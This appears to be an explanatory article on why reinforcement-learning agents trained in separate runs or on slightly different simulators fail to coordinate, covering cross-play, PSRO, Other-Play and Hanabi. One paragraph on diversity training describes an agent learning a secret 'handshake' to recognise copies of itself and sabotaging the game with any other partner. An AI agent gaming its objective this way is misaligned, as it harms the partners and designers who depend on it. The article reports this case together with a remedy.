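# Coordination failures between reinforcement learners trained in slightly different environments

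## How separately trained agents can fail together

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error. The program, called an agent, acts in an environment (usually a simulator) and receives a numerical reward. A learning algorithm then adjusts the agent so that actions that led to more reward become more likely. The result is a policy, a rule that assigns a probability to each available action given everything the agent has observed so far.

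Agents trained together by reinforcement learning often get very good at a joint task. But if one agent from each of two equally good teams is paired with the other, the new pair can do badly, sometimes about as badly as two untrained agents. This failure comes partly from chance in training. It may also come from designers training their agents on slightly different versions of the task, but researchers have measured that effect much less.

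### The task on paper

Suppose two robots have to carry a sofa from a van up to a flat. Researchers write down tasks of this kind as a Dec-POMDP, short for decentralised partially observable Markov decision process. It has these parts:

- states: where the sofa and both robots are, how far the sofa is tilted, whether the door is open;
- actions for each robot, such as step, lift, tilt left, tilt right, wait;
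- observations, meaning what each robot gets to see of the state (the robot in front sees the doorway, the robot at the back mostly sees sofa);
- transitions, which give the chance of each next state from the present state and the two robots' actions. If both push, the sofa moves; if one pushes while the other waits, it probably jams against the banister;
- a reward that both robots share, say 10 points when the sofa stands in the living room, minus something for each scratch on the wall.

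Both robots act at the same time, each on its own partial view. In the notation of Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, agent $i$ has a policy $\pi^i$ that maps its own history of observations and actions to probabilities for its next action. The team as a whole tries to maximise its expected return

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots\right]$$

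Here $\pi$ is the joint policy (all the robots' policies taken together), $r_t$ is the reward the robots share at step $t$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all the ways an attempt can go. The discount factor $\gamma$, where $0 \le \gamma < 1$, makes later rewards count for less.

The return $J$ is a team score, so the back robot's policy can only be scored with a given partner. The back robot depends even more on its partner because it cannot see the stairs. Over thousands of attempts, it may learn to treat a short pause by the front robot as the sign of a step. Another pair, trained in a separate run, might use a tug on the sofa instead. Both signals work within their own pairs, but a robot from one pair will misread a robot from the other.

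### Several right answers

In the smallest version of the problem, two cars meet on a narrow road, and each keeps to its left or its right. Each cell of the table gives the payoff that both cars receive.

| | Other car keeps left | Other car keeps right |
|---|---|---|
| This car keeps left | 1 | 0 |
| This car keeps right | 0 | 1 |

This is a common-interest game, in which all agents receive the same payoff. In a mixed-motive game, their interests only partly overlap. Real drivers do not share every goal, but *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) argues that two autonomous vehicles on the same road are close enough to a common-interest game, because a collision harms both far more than either could gain by risky overtaking.

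An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no agent can gain by changing only its own. Both cars keeping left is an equilibrium, because a car that switches lowers its payoff from 1 to 0. Both keeping right is an equilibrium for the same reason. In a third equilibrium, each driver picks a side by tossing a fair coin. Left and right both have an average payoff of 0.5 against a driver who does this, so neither driver gains by changing, and the cars crash half the time.

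Keeping left is a convention, meaning one of several equally good ways to act together, which succeeds only if all partners follow it. David Lewis gave the classic philosophical analysis of conventions in 1969. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007), Lewis counts a regularity in a recurring situation as a convention if everyone conforms to it, expects the others to conform, has roughly the same preferences over the outcomes, and prefers general conformity so long as nearly all the others conform. There must also be an incompatible alternative that people would have preferred to follow if nearly everyone else had followed it, and all of this must be common knowledge in the group. *Convention for One Thought* (2026) describes Lewis's account as still arguably the received view, and gives greetings as the classic example, since some groups shake hands, some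 bow, and some kiss on the cheek. Work on reinforcement learning uses the word with fewer conditions, and does not require a trained network to expect anything of its partners. It keeps Lewis's ideas that the choice of convention is arbitrary and that a convention fails if only some partners follow it.

In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, such as chess or two-player poker, an equilibrium strategy guarantees its payoff whatever the opponent does, and all optimal policies are interchangeable. A designer can therefore train an agent against itself and then pair it with any opponent. Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, show how this approach fails in cooperative tasks, using the example of robots that must avoid each other in a corridor-like encounter. Each training run randomly produces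 either robots that swerve left or robots that swerve right, so robots from different runs crash half the time. This is the same as the coin-toss result in the table, even though each robot always swerves the same way.

If two training runs independently settle at random on one of two equally good conventions, they agree half the time. With ten conventions, they agree one time in ten. A longer task can contain many small conventions, such as who goes first or what a pause means. With five separate two-way choices, two runs agree on all of them one time in 32.

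### Self-play and cross-play

Self-play means training, or testing, an agent with the partners it learned with or with copies of itself. Cross-play means testing agents from separate training runs as a team. Since the two places in a team may differ (front of the sofa, back of the sofa), Wolski and colleagues average over both ways of mixing two joint policies:

$$XP(A, B) = \frac{J(A_{\text{front}}, B_{\text{back}}) + J(B_{\text{front}}, A_{\text{back}})}{2}$$

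Here $A_{\text{front}}$ is the policy of the front robot from run A, $B_{\text{back}}$ that of the back robot from run B, and so on.

Researchers usually report the results as a matrix with one row and one column per training run. The numbers below are invented average scores, out of 10, for sofa-carrying robots from four runs.

| Invented scores | Run A | Run B | Run C | Run D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
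| Run A | 9 | 1 | 8 | 3 |
| Run B | 1 | 9 | 2 | 8 |
| Run C | 8 | 2 | 10 | 2 |
| Run D | 3 | 8 | 2 | 8 |

The diagonal cells hold the self-play scores, which average (9 + 9 + 10 + 8) / 4 = 9. The off-diagonal cells hold the cross-play scores. Each pair appears twice, so counting it once gives a mean of (1 + 8 + 3 + 2 + 8 + 2) / 6 = 4. The gap between the means is 9 − 4 = 5 points. The gap would be small if the agents did about as well with partners from other training runs as with their own. A gap this wide means that they rely heavily on habits from their own training run.

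Two of the six cross-play pairs score 8, though, while the other four score between 1 and 3. Runs A and C evidently share one convention and runs B and D another, so the mean of 4 isn't typical of any pair. Wolski and colleagues report that real cross-play scores cluster in a similar way, and they therefore warn against using a small number of runs. If the invented experiment had included only runs A and C, the gap would have been 1.5 points and the coordination problem would have looked minor.

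### Meeting a stranger

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, made success in cross-play a goal, where it had been a diagnostic. They ask which learning rule several independent designers should agree to use when their agents will have to work together on tasks nobody knows in advance and the designers cannot coordinate on strategies beforehand. Their example is cars from different manufacturers, which meet in new traffic situations every day. In the corresponding test, each designer trains a whole team, keeps one member and discards the rest. The agents they kept then play one episode together, with no record of each other's past behaviour and no time to retrain.

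Zero-shot coordination is success with an unfamiliar partner at the first meeting, when the agents' designers have agreed on at most a general training method. It differs from the older problem of ad hoc teamwork, in which an agent has to fit into a team of arbitrary strangers, because the partner's designer is working on the same problem with a similar approach.

What the designers may agree on has changed slightly from paper to paper. Hu and colleagues let them share a learning algorithm but no labels for actions or observations, which rules out conventions such as "always take the one called left". People often rely on such labels, as when two friends who have lost each other in New York guess at a famous meeting place. *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025), by Muglich, Forkel and colleagues, has the designers agree on a learning rule that each implements alone, with no agreement on seeds.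 Treutlein and colleagues would allow agreement only on high-level ideas, and bar shared seeds, parameters and code, though they concede that the line between a high-level idea and an implementation detail is vague.

Two agents that share a goal could avoid these failures by talking. One can announce what it will do and the other can follow, and neither has a reason to lie. Hammond and colleagues accept this, and expect miscoordination to become less of a problem as AI systems get better at communicating and at reasoning about each other. They think the danger remains when agents must make split-second decisions or when sending messages takes too many resources. Two cars closing on each other are a fairly good example.

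### One simulator for everybody

Zero-shot coordination in this form also assumes that the task is common knowledge. A fact is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that the others know it, and so on without end. This is stronger than everyone knowing it. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001), every student in a class knows that the instructor will be late, yet each may believe that she is the only one who knows. Once somebody says it out loud, each student knows that the others know, and knows that they know that she knows.

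For reinforcement learners the condition has a very concrete meaning. According to Anwar, Pandian and colleagues (2024), in *Noisy Zero-Shot Coordination*, it amounts to every designer training on an identical and exact copy of the same simulator. (Strictly, two firms could own identical simulators by accident and not know it. For a policy from self-play this hardly matters, because its training partners always faced the same version of the task, and nothing in training rewarded it for hedging against any other case.)

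Assuming that separately trained agents share a simulator is fine for a card game with fixed rules. But two firms that build furniture-moving robots would have to exchange code or agree in advance on every detail, such as how slippery the stairs are, how fast a partner can lift, and how large the penalty for a scratch is. They seem unlikely to do this in zero-shot coordination, which is about parties that do not know each other. It is also odd to forbid designers to share a random seed and then assume that they share a whole simulator. Many real tasks are also hard to describe exactly, such as rescue work in an earthquake zone by robots from several manufacturers, an example given by Anwar and colleagues.

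### What may differ between two training runs

From the smallest difference to the most deliberate:

1. The random seed, the number that starts the random-number generator. It fixes the initial weights of the network and the accidents of early exploration.
2. Code and hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate). Two teams can implement one algorithm with different networks, different schedules and different ways of capping an update.
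3. Payoffs. One simulator charges 0.1 for a scratch and the other 0.3.
4. Partner abilities. An agent that learned beside fast, far-sighted partners meets one that is slow or can see only two squares ahead.
5. Layouts. The agents practised on different floor plans.
6. Taught rules. The designers leave nothing to chance and teach a convention outright, as Hammond and colleagues did when they trained two language models on the American and the Indian rule for making way for emergency vehicles.

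Changing the random seed leaves the Dec-POMDP unchanged. Changing the code is supposed to do the same, but Wolski and colleagues include the discount factor among the implementation details they vary, even though $\gamma$ is also part of their formal definition of the task. Different payoffs change the reward function, different abilities change the transitions or the observations, and different layouts change the states and how they connect. Taught rules need not change the task, since they fix the convention.

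When two agents train on different versions of a task, the version in which they finally meet (the true environment) may be one that neither trained on. Anwar and colleagues study this case, which they call noisy zero-shot coordination, where each agent sees only its own noisy version of the task.

### Three causes behind one low score

If robots from two firms drop a sofa they are carrying up the stairs together, one of them may simply be bad at carrying sofas. An incompetent agent fails with every partner, including those it trained with, so it has a low self-play score on the diagonal of the cross-play matrix. Wolski and colleagues discard training set-ups whose self-play scores fall below a threshold before they look at cross-play. Without that step, a weak agent lowers every average that includes it, and its incompetence can be mistaken for a coordination problem.

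Two competent robots can also fail together because their conventions clash. For example, one tilts the sofa left at the landing and the other tilts it right. In the cross-play matrix, the diagonal scores are high because each robot works well with the partner it trained with, while the off-diagonal scores, for robots from different firms, are low. This can happen even if both firms used the same simulator.

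The remaining possibility is that different versions of the task shaped the robots' policies. Suppose the house has a front staircase and a back staircase, and both firms trained their robots to take the quicker one. In the first firm's simulator, the back stairs take 40 seconds and the front stairs take 42, so its robot takes the back stairs. In the second firm's simulator, the back stairs take 45 seconds and the front stairs take 42, so its robot takes the front stairs. Both robots apply the same rule correctly, and more training in the same two simulators would only reinforce their different choices.

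In practice, the causes are hard to separate. A competent robot with an unfamiliar partner can end up in a situation it never encountered in training, where it may behave as clumsily as an untrained one. Whether to call that incompetence or a clash of conventions is partly a matter of taste. The effect of differing beliefs is easier to isolate, at least in the laboratory. An experimenter can train both agents on one simulator with different seeds, measure the gap, and then repeat this with two slightly different simulators. Only the increase in the gap can be attributed to the difference between the simulators, because different seeds can produce a gap on their own.

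## Separate runs of the same gridworld game

Agents from two training runs that differ only in the random seed can earn less reward when they swap partners across runs. That drop is the baseline for judging any further harm from different payoffs or abilities. *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) measured it three years before Hu and colleagues made success in cross-play, where agents play with partners from other runs, a goal.

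### Laser tag, apples and meeting points

Two agents move around a grid of open squares and walls. Each sees only its surroundings: 17 squares ahead, 10 to either side and 2 behind. At every step it can turn, walk, sidestep, stand still or fire a beam of light straight ahead (two further actions combine a step forward with a turn). Both agents act at the same time, and an episode lasts 1000 steps. The experiments used three games:

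- In laser tag, an agent scores a point when it has hit the other twice with its beam. The agent it hit jumps to a starting square.
- In gathering, each apple is worth one point to the agent that collects it, and apples grow back at a fixed rate.
- In pathfind, each agent has its own destination, and both score a point when both have arrived.

Only pathfind is a common-interest game. Laser tag has mildly mixed motives, since the agent that gets hit loses time and position but no points.

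The agents were independent learners, meaning that each ran its own learning algorithm and treated the other agent as part of the environment. This is the simplest way to train several agents, because any single-agent algorithm works. But each agent only encounters the partner it trains with. Lanctot and colleagues describe the result as overfitting, the usual term for a model matching its training examples so closely that it does badly on new ones.

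### The joint-policy correlation matrix

To measure the overfitting, they ran each experiment several times and changed only the seed. Every run produced one policy for player 1 and one for player 2. They then filled in a matrix in which the entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the two players' combined score, averaged over 100 episodes, when player 1 comes from run $i$ and player 2 from run $j$. They call this a joint-policy correlation matrix. With $\bar{D}$ for the mean of the diagonal (self-play) and $\bar{O}$ for the mean of all other cells (cross-play), the average proportional loss is

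$$R_- = \frac{\bar{D} - \bar{O}}{\bar{D}}$$

A loss of 0 means that agents from different runs score as well together as agents from the same run, and a loss of 1 means that they score nothing. (For the invented sofa robots of the previous section, it would be 5/9, or 0.56.) On the smallest laser-tag map, small2, pairs from the same run averaged 30.44 points and pairs from different runs 20.03, so

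$$R_- = \frac{30.44 - 20.03}{30.44} = \frac{10.41}{30.44} = 0.342$$

On this map, an agent would therefore probably score about a third lower with a partner whose training differed only in the random seed.

| Game and map | Same run | Different runs | Reported loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laser tag, small2 | 30.44 | 20.03 | 34.2% |
| Laser tag, small3 | 23.06 | 9.06 | 62.5% |
| Laser tag, small4 | 20.15 | 5.71 | 71.7% |
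| Gathering | 147.34 | 146.89 | 0.3% |
| Pathfind | 108.73 | 106.32 | 2.2% |

(The means for small3 actually give 60.7%, slightly less than the reported figure.)

The loss doubles between the smallest laser-tag map and the largest. Lanctot and colleagues attribute this to visibility, since an agent sees nearly all of small2 but a smaller share of the bigger maps. That is plausible because when the other player is out of sight, an agent has to act on where it expects that player to be, and it has learned what to expect from only one player. But the maps also differ in size and shape, so the experiment does not isolate visibility. The learning algorithm seems to matter less, since the effect was similar with deep Q-learning, another common algorithm.

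Gathering and pathfind show almost no loss, presumably because each agent can collect apples or walk to its destination without depending much on how the other does it. Pathfind's players share every point, so a shared reward evidently does not cause the problem unless there are also several incompatible ways of playing.

In *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2017), the only game in which pairing players from different runs caused a serious loss is one where the players shoot at each other. Each score is the sum of both players' points, so a low score means that there were few tags altogether, not that one player beat the other badly. On small4, players from the same run made about 20 tags per episode and players from different runs fewer than 6. They had probably learned where to find one particular opponent. This is clearly overfitting to another agent,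 but it is weaker evidence about teams with a common goal. An anonymous referee's complaint in the NIPS reviews that the experiments contained no collaborative games therefore has some force, although it overlooks pathfind, unless the referee had an earlier draft.

### Answering a mixture of partners

Lanctot and colleagues proposed a remedy called policy-space response oracles, or PSRO. In game theory, a best response is the strategy that scores highest against given strategies of the other players, and an oracle here is a procedure that finds one. PSRO works like this:

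1. Give each player a set containing a single policy, which acts at random.
2. Let every policy of player 1 play every policy of player 2 in simulation, and record the average payoffs in a table.
3. From the table, compute a meta-strategy for each player, which assigns a probability to each policy in that player's set.
4. Train a new policy for each player by reinforcement learning. In every training episode, draw the other player's policy from its meta-strategy and keep that policy fixed.
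5. Add the new policies to the sets, fill in the missing entries of the table, and go back to step 3.

A small example shows the benefit of step 4. Suppose the robot at the back of the sofa has to know when a stair is coming. One front robot in the set pauses before each stair, and another tugs on the sofa instead. The back robot could learn to rely on pauses, or it could feel for every stair with its own foot, which is slower but works with any front robot. The scores are invented.

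| Back robot's policy | Partner that pauses | Partner that tugs |
|---|---|---|
| Relies on pauses | 9 | 1 |
| Feels for each stair | 7 | 7 |

If the pausing partner appears with probability $p$, relying on pauses earns $9p + 1(1-p) = 1 + 8p$ on average. This exceeds the 7 earned by feeling its way with either partner only when $p$ is above 0.75. An agent trained only with the pausing partner has $p = 1$, so it learns to rely on pauses. With an even mixture of partners, relying on pauses earns only 5 on average, so training favours feeling its way.

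Several older algorithms are special cases of PSRO that differ in their meta-strategy. Putting all the weight on the newest policy, which is still learning, gives independent learning. Putting equal weight on all earlier policies gives fictitious play, a method from the 1950s. Using an equilibrium of the payoff table gives the double oracle algorithm. Lanctot and colleagues object to double oracle because a game may have several equilibria, and a policy trained against one of them overfits to it, like a car that has trained only against left-keeping cars.

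They wanted every policy to keep some weight, and tried three ways of computing such a meta-strategy. Their own, projected replicator dynamics, borrows an equation from evolutionary game theory:

$$\frac{dx_k}{dt} = x_k\left[(\mathbf{A}\mathbf{y})_k - \mathbf{x}^{T}\mathbf{A}\mathbf{y}\right]$$

$x_k$ is the probability of player 1's policy number $k$, $\mathbf{x}$ and $\mathbf{y}$ are the two players' meta-strategies, and $\mathbf{A}$ is the table of player 1's payoffs. The first term in the brackets is the average payoff of policy $k$ against $\mathbf{y}$, and the second is the average payoff of player 1's whole mixture. A policy's probability rises if it does better than the mixture and falls if it does worse. After each small step, the algorithm adjusts the probabilities so that none is below $\gamma/(K+1)$, where $K+1$ is the number of policies and $\gamma$ is a setting. With 11 policies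 and $\gamma = 0.4$, this minimum is about 0.036. A partner that rare would not stop the robot from relying on pauses, so the minimum helps only if the remaining probability is also reasonably spread out.

PSRO draws each player's policy separately. If both players' sets contain "keep left" and "keep right" with equal weight, half the drawn pairs crash. *Multi-Agent Training beyond Zero-Sum with Correlated Equilibrium Meta-Solvers* (2021) extends PSRO with a single distribution over joint policies, which can put half its weight on "both left" and half on "both right". This coordinates policies inside one training process, but two cars from different manufacturers don't draw from the same joint distribution when they meet.

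### Ten levels in parallel

Full PSRO is slow because each new policy may have to relearn basic skills, and its payoff table needs $K^n$ entries for $n$ players with $K$ policies each. For the gridworld games, Lanctot and colleagues ran an approximation called deep cognitive hierarchies (DCH). They fixed the number of levels at ten and trained one policy for each player at each level, all in parallel. Level 0 policies act at random. Each higher-level policy trains against a mixture of the other player's policies at its own level and below. It regularly loads new copies of them from a shared disk, but these are always slightly out of date. Each process updates its meta-strategy from the scores of sampled episodes instead of storing a payoff table.

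| Laser-tag map | Same run, DCH | Different runs, DCH | Reported loss, DCH | Reported loss, independent learners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| small2 | 28.20 | 26.63 | 5.5% | 34.2% |
| small3 | 27.00 | 23.45 | 8.2% | 62.5% |
| small4 | 18.72 | 15.90 | 15.0% | 71.7% |

The means for small3 give a loss of 13.1%, which again differs from the reported figure, this time by more. The improvement is large by either figure. On small4, DCH agents from different runs scored 15.90 points together, compared with 5.71 for independent learners. DCH also slightly lowered scores with familiar partners on two of the three maps. In pathfind, where there was hardly any loss to repair, it lowered scores within a run by about a sixth, from 108.73 to 90.15, and scores across runs also fell.

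On small4, the loss was 24.6% with three levels, 15.6% with five and 15.0% with ten, so five levels would have done nearly as well as ten. Lanctot and colleagues also tested the highest-level policy without the mixture. It lost 14.7% on small2 and 27% on small3, which they take as a sign that the mixture is important during play too. But on small4 the highest-level policy lost 11.8%, less than the mixture did.

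Both players in all these cross-play tests came from DCH runs, so the figures measure how well two designers would do if both had agreed to use DCH. This is close to the later definition of zero-shot coordination. The figures do not show how a DCH agent would do with an independent learner.

### What to put in the pool

Later researchers mostly split the idea into two stages. They first build a pool of partners, often called a population, and then train one agent as a best response to the whole pool. In Fictitious Co-Play, for example, the pool consists of pairs trained with different seeds, with copies saved at the start, middle and end of training so that it includes clumsy partners. Maximum-entropy population training instead rewards the pool for varied behaviour. (Other-Play needs no pool, because it works on the symmetries of the task.)

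Whatever the method, the agent is prepared only for partners that resemble those in the pool. If no front robot in the pool whistled to signal stairs, the back robot won't know what a whistle means. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) trained ten agents with each of three self-play algorithms and tested all 900 pairings. Each agent had trained with a copy of itself, so the paper compared a new partner's choices with the agent's own. Cross-play scores rose with similarity, and the linear correlation was strong. The correlation could have other causes (two skilled agents may resemble each other because both are skilled), but it is consistent with agents being prepared only for partners like those they trained with.

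A designer might therefore try to force variety by training each new partner to score well with itself and badly with the partners already in the pool. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) explains that the new partner can meet this target by learning a handshake, an otherwise pointless action that shows whether its teammate is a copy. It plays properly if it gets the expected reply and sabotages the game otherwise. The handshake barely lowers its self-play score, so the pool can gain a saboteur instead of a partner with another workable convention. The paper's remedy is to make each situation equally likely to come from self-play or cross-play during training, so that the partner cannot tell which it is in.

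### Rotating partners among drones and observers

Building a pool takes computing time, so it matters whether plain training does as badly as the laser-tag results suggest. LeRoy and Kolb (2025), in *IPPO Learns the Game, Not the Team*, tested this in the Heterogeneous Multi-Agent Challenge, a simulation in which two drones chase moving targets with help from two observers. When an observer spots a target, nearby drones can see it too. Drones drain their batteries as they fly and recharge by capturing targets.

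The plain method was independent proximal policy optimisation (IPPO), in which every agent runs its own copy of a standard learning algorithm that limits how much one update can change a policy. A second method, rotation policy training, gave each of the four agents three policies that learned by different algorithms, and drew one policy per agent for each episode. Each policy was active only a third of the time, so rotation needed 9 million steps to give every policy the 3 million that IPPO had. In a third method, all drones shared one network and all observers shared another. To test the methods, LeRoy and Kolb replaced one randomly chosen agent per episode with an agent trained by another algorithm, double deep Q-learning.

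| Method | Familiar team (mean ± standard deviation) | One unfamiliar teammate (mean ± standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| Shared networks | −4.20 ± 24.71 | 6.00 ± 35.93 |
| IPPO | 125.06 ± 141.62 | 129.38 ± 153.70 |
| Rotation | 153.38 ± 157.39 | 174.52 ± 180.29 |

IPPO's mean was slightly higher with the newcomer than with its own team. Rotation's mean in the test was 35% higher than IPPO's, but LeRoy and Kolb judge the difference not statistically significant because the standard deviations are so large. They conclude that IPPO had learned the game itself, and that a varied set of partners may be unnecessary here.

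The second half of that conclusion is less certain than the first. A standard deviation measures how much single episodes vary, while the uncertainty of a mean shrinks as episodes accumulate. If the figures describe single episodes, a difference of 45 points would be statistically significant at the usual 5% level with about 106 episodes per method. Even then, the difference might reflect one lucky training run. So the experiment does not establish that rotation is useless. It is evidence against the expectation that IPPO must collapse, though the test was fairly easy, with only one unfamiliar agent in a team of four.

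LeRoy and Kolb suggest that IPPO generalises because its teammates keep changing as they learn, which stops an agent from settling into a handshake. This can hardly be the whole explanation, because the independent learners in laser tag also had a partner that kept changing, and they lost up to 72%. The task itself seems a better explanation. An observer helps a drone by being near a target, since the simulator passes on the sighting, so the drone has no signal to misread. In this respect the game resembles pathfind more than laser tag.

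They also attribute the poor result of the shared networks partly to handshakes. But these networks' agents scored below zero with their own team, so they had not learned the task, and their cross-play score is weak evidence about conventions.

IPPO does fail in other games, such as tag. *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion* (2026) trained agents to chase a runner together. The IPPO chasers did well in training, though some left the work to their partner, and their scores dropped sharply in cross-play. Chasers trained with SRPO, a risk-averse method, scored slightly lower in training but lost almost nothing in cross-play. Part of the test replaced the runner rather than a fellow chaser, so not all of the drop is a failure between teammates. Even so, the same algorithm can hold up in cross-play in one game and fail in another, so a good result in one game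 doesn't justify skipping the test in others.

### One policy for every partner, or several

A larger pool should prepare an agent for more unfamiliar partners, but it also makes training harder. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a small signalling game. An agent, Alice, sees a random number from 1 to 4 and picks one of four letters. Her partner, Bob, sees the letter and guesses the number, for 1 point if he is right and −1 if he is wrong. Either agent can quit a round for 0 points. Bob then sees the true number, and the game lasts 16 rounds.

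There are 24 ways to match four letters to four numbers. If all are equally likely, a guess about a new letter scores 1/4 − 3/4 = −0.5 points on average, so a policy without memory does best by bailing out every time and finishing with 0. A policy with memory can bail out until it has seen the meaning of three letters, work out the fourth, and then guess correctly for the rest of the game. This scores about 11.7 points on average, because numbers can repeat and three different letters take about 4.3 rounds to appear. Reinforcement learning has to find this longer plan by trial and error, and it can easily get stuck on a policy that always bails out.

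In the experiment, a single best response to a small pool of Alices did about as well as the method Ni and colleagues propose. With larger pools, it did worse than their method, as training settled on one fixed compromise for all partners. The sofa robot that feels for every stair makes this kind of compromise. It is safe with any partner, but slower than a robot that notices within a few steps whether its partner pauses or tugs.

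Their alternative is to train several specialists and choose between them during play. It first groups the partners in the pool by how well they cooperate with one another. In the notation of the sofa example, the similarity of runs A and B is

$$s(A,B) = \frac{J(A_{\text{front}}, B_{\text{back}}) + J(B_{\text{front}}, A_{\text{back}})}{J(A_{\text{front}}, A_{\text{back}}) + J(B_{\text{front}}, B_{\text{back}})}$$

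For the invented sofa matrix, runs A and C have a similarity of (8 + 8)/(9 + 10) = 0.84, while A and B have only (1 + 1)/(9 + 9) = 0.11. A clustering algorithm would put A and C in one group and B and D in another. The method then trains one best response for each group. It also trains a network for each group, and one for all groups together, to predict a partner's next action. When a new partner arrives, the method compares each group's predictions with those of the general network, which has learned to predict any partner's actions from its past behaviour. It then uses the best response for the group whose predictions have been closest so far. The paper's title refers to theory of mind, the psychologists' term for the ability to infer what others intend.

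Ni and colleagues tested this in Overcooked, a simulated kitchen where two cooks make and deliver onion soup. With ten partners in the pool and ten new ones for the test, the method equalled or beat a single best response in six of seven kitchens when the cooks could see everything, and in all seven when their view was limited. In the hardest kitchen, the researchers also varied the pool from 5 to 75 partners. Both methods improved as the pool grew, but the specialists gained more. The compromise that stalled in the signalling game therefore still benefited from extra partners in this richer task.

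Ni and colleagues made the partners differ by training them with slightly different payoffs. Each partner had its own random bonuses and penalties for events such as picking up a plate or putting an item on the counter. They did not compare these partners with ones trained on identical payoffs, so the study does not show how much harm the payoff differences do on their own.

The test partners were also produced by the same procedure as the pool, so they were new but of a familiar kind, and their policies were fixed. The method did best when it judged a partner on the entire episode so far, which makes sense as long as the partner never changes its strategy. Ni and colleagues point out that a shorter memory would make the method more flexible with a partner that also adapts.

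## Hanabi and Yokai: symmetries, settings and code

The gridworld agents lost the most with unfamiliar partners when a good move depended on the partner's habits. In the card game Hanabi, whether a move is good nearly always depends on those habits, so Hanabi became the main testing ground for zero-shot coordination. It is also where researchers began to pair agents that differed in their networks and training settings as well as their random seeds.

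### Hints and private codes

Hanabi is a cooperative game for two to five players. Each card has one of five colours and a rank from 1 to 5, and the team builds one stack per colour in order of rank. Every card on a stack is worth a point, so the maximum score is 25. The game is difficult because players see everyone's cards except their own. On each turn, a player plays a card, discards one, or gives a partner a hint by pointing out all the cards of one colour or one rank in that partner's hand. If a player plays a card out of order, the team loses one of its three lives.

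Hints are limited, and a hint's literal content is often not enough to act on. If Alice points out Bob's two blue cards, Bob still doesn't know their ranks. But two agents that train together can give the hint an additional meaning. In an example from *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity*, "blue" means "play your leftmost card", whatever colour that card is. Such a code conveys an instruction in a single action, which raises the self-play score, so training reinforces it.

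Nothing in the game favours blue for this purpose over red or green. With five colours and five positions in the hand, there are 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 ways to give each position its own colour, and two training runs that each chose one at random would almost never choose the same one. Hu and colleagues found a case in which one agent hinted the fifth colour to make its partner discard the first card, while an agent from another run took the same hint as an instruction to play the second card.

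They trained agents with SAD (Simplified Action Decoder), then among the best methods for Hanabi, and with a variant in which the agent also has to predict whether each of its cards is playable, discardable or not certain to be either. They trained both with and without Other-Play, their own method. For each of the four combinations, they trained 12 models, using four network architectures with three seeds each.

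| Training method | Self-play | Cross-play | Cross-play without the worst model |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 | 3.02 |
| SAD, Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 | 18.28 |
| SAD, extra task | 24.09 | 17.65 | 21.09 |
| SAD, extra task, Other-Play | 24.06 | 22.07 | 22.49 |

These figures date from 2020 and newer methods have passed them, but they still show how severe the problem can be. Plain SAD agents score almost 24 with their own partners and 2.5 with other SAD agents' partners, a loss of 89%, worse than any in laser tag. Self-play scores don't predict this loss, since all four methods score about the same in self-play.

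The extra task helped more than Other-Play did, even though it has nothing to do with unfamiliar partners. Hu and colleagues think the task encourages agents to act on what they literally know about their cards, which is the same in every run.

The 12 models differ in both architecture and seed, so the averages do not show how much each difference contributes. With Other-Play, the simplest networks cooperated almost perfectly with one another, and different strategies appeared as the networks became more complicated. So larger networks may have the capacity for more elaborate codes.

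### Relabelling the game

Other-Play removes codes that depend on arbitrary labels. It starts from the symmetries of the task, which are the relabellings of states, actions and observations that leave it unchanged. In Hanabi, swapping blue and red everywhere gives the same game, as does any of the 120 ways to rearrange the colours.

Ordinary self-play looks for the joint policy with the highest return $J(\pi^1, \pi^2)$. Other-Play instead maximises

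$$J_{OP}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\phi \sim \Phi}\left[J(\pi^1, \phi(\pi^2))\right]$$

Here $\Phi$ is the set of symmetries, $\phi$ is one of them drawn at random, and $\phi(\pi^2)$ is the partner's policy after the relabelling. In practice, the training program gives each agent its own random relabelling at the start of every episode, so Bob may see green where Alice sees blue. If Alice tries to use "blue" to mean "play your leftmost card", the colour Bob sees changes from episode to episode, and he can't learn the convention. A literal hint still works, because the colour of the hint and the colour of the cards change together.

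Hu and colleagues illustrate the effect with ten levers. Two strangers each pull one lever and get a reward only if they pull the same one. The reward is 1 for any of nine identical-looking levers and 0.9 for the tenth.

Suppose each agent pulls the tenth lever with probability $q$ and otherwise pulls a particular favourite among the nine. In self-play both can share a favourite, and their average return is

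$$J = 0.9q^2 + (1-q)^2$$

This is highest at $q = 0$, where it equals 1. Under Other-Play, the relabelling turns the partner's favourite into a random one of the nine, so the two match there only one time in nine:

$$J_{OP} = 0.9q^2 + \frac{(1-q)^2}{9}$$

Now $q = 0$ gives 0.11, $q = 1$ gives 0.9, and every value in between gives less than 0.9. Other-Play therefore picks the lever that self-play would never choose. In the experiment, agents trained by Other-Play earned 0.9 with both their training partners and new partners, while self-play agents earned 1 in training but failed to coordinate with new partners.

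A varied pool of partners would not have helped here. As Treutlein and colleagues point out, an agent that trains as a best response to many self-play agents meets partners spread over the nine levers that pay 1. Its best reply is to pull one of those nine, for an average payoff of 0.11, and it would never discover the tenth lever because no partner in the pool uses it. This may explain why Hu and colleagues found that neither populations nor cognitive hierarchies, the idea behind the method that had worked well in laser tag, succeeded in Hanabi. In one of these attempts, agents at level five scored 7.22 with their own partners and 2.04 in cross-play.

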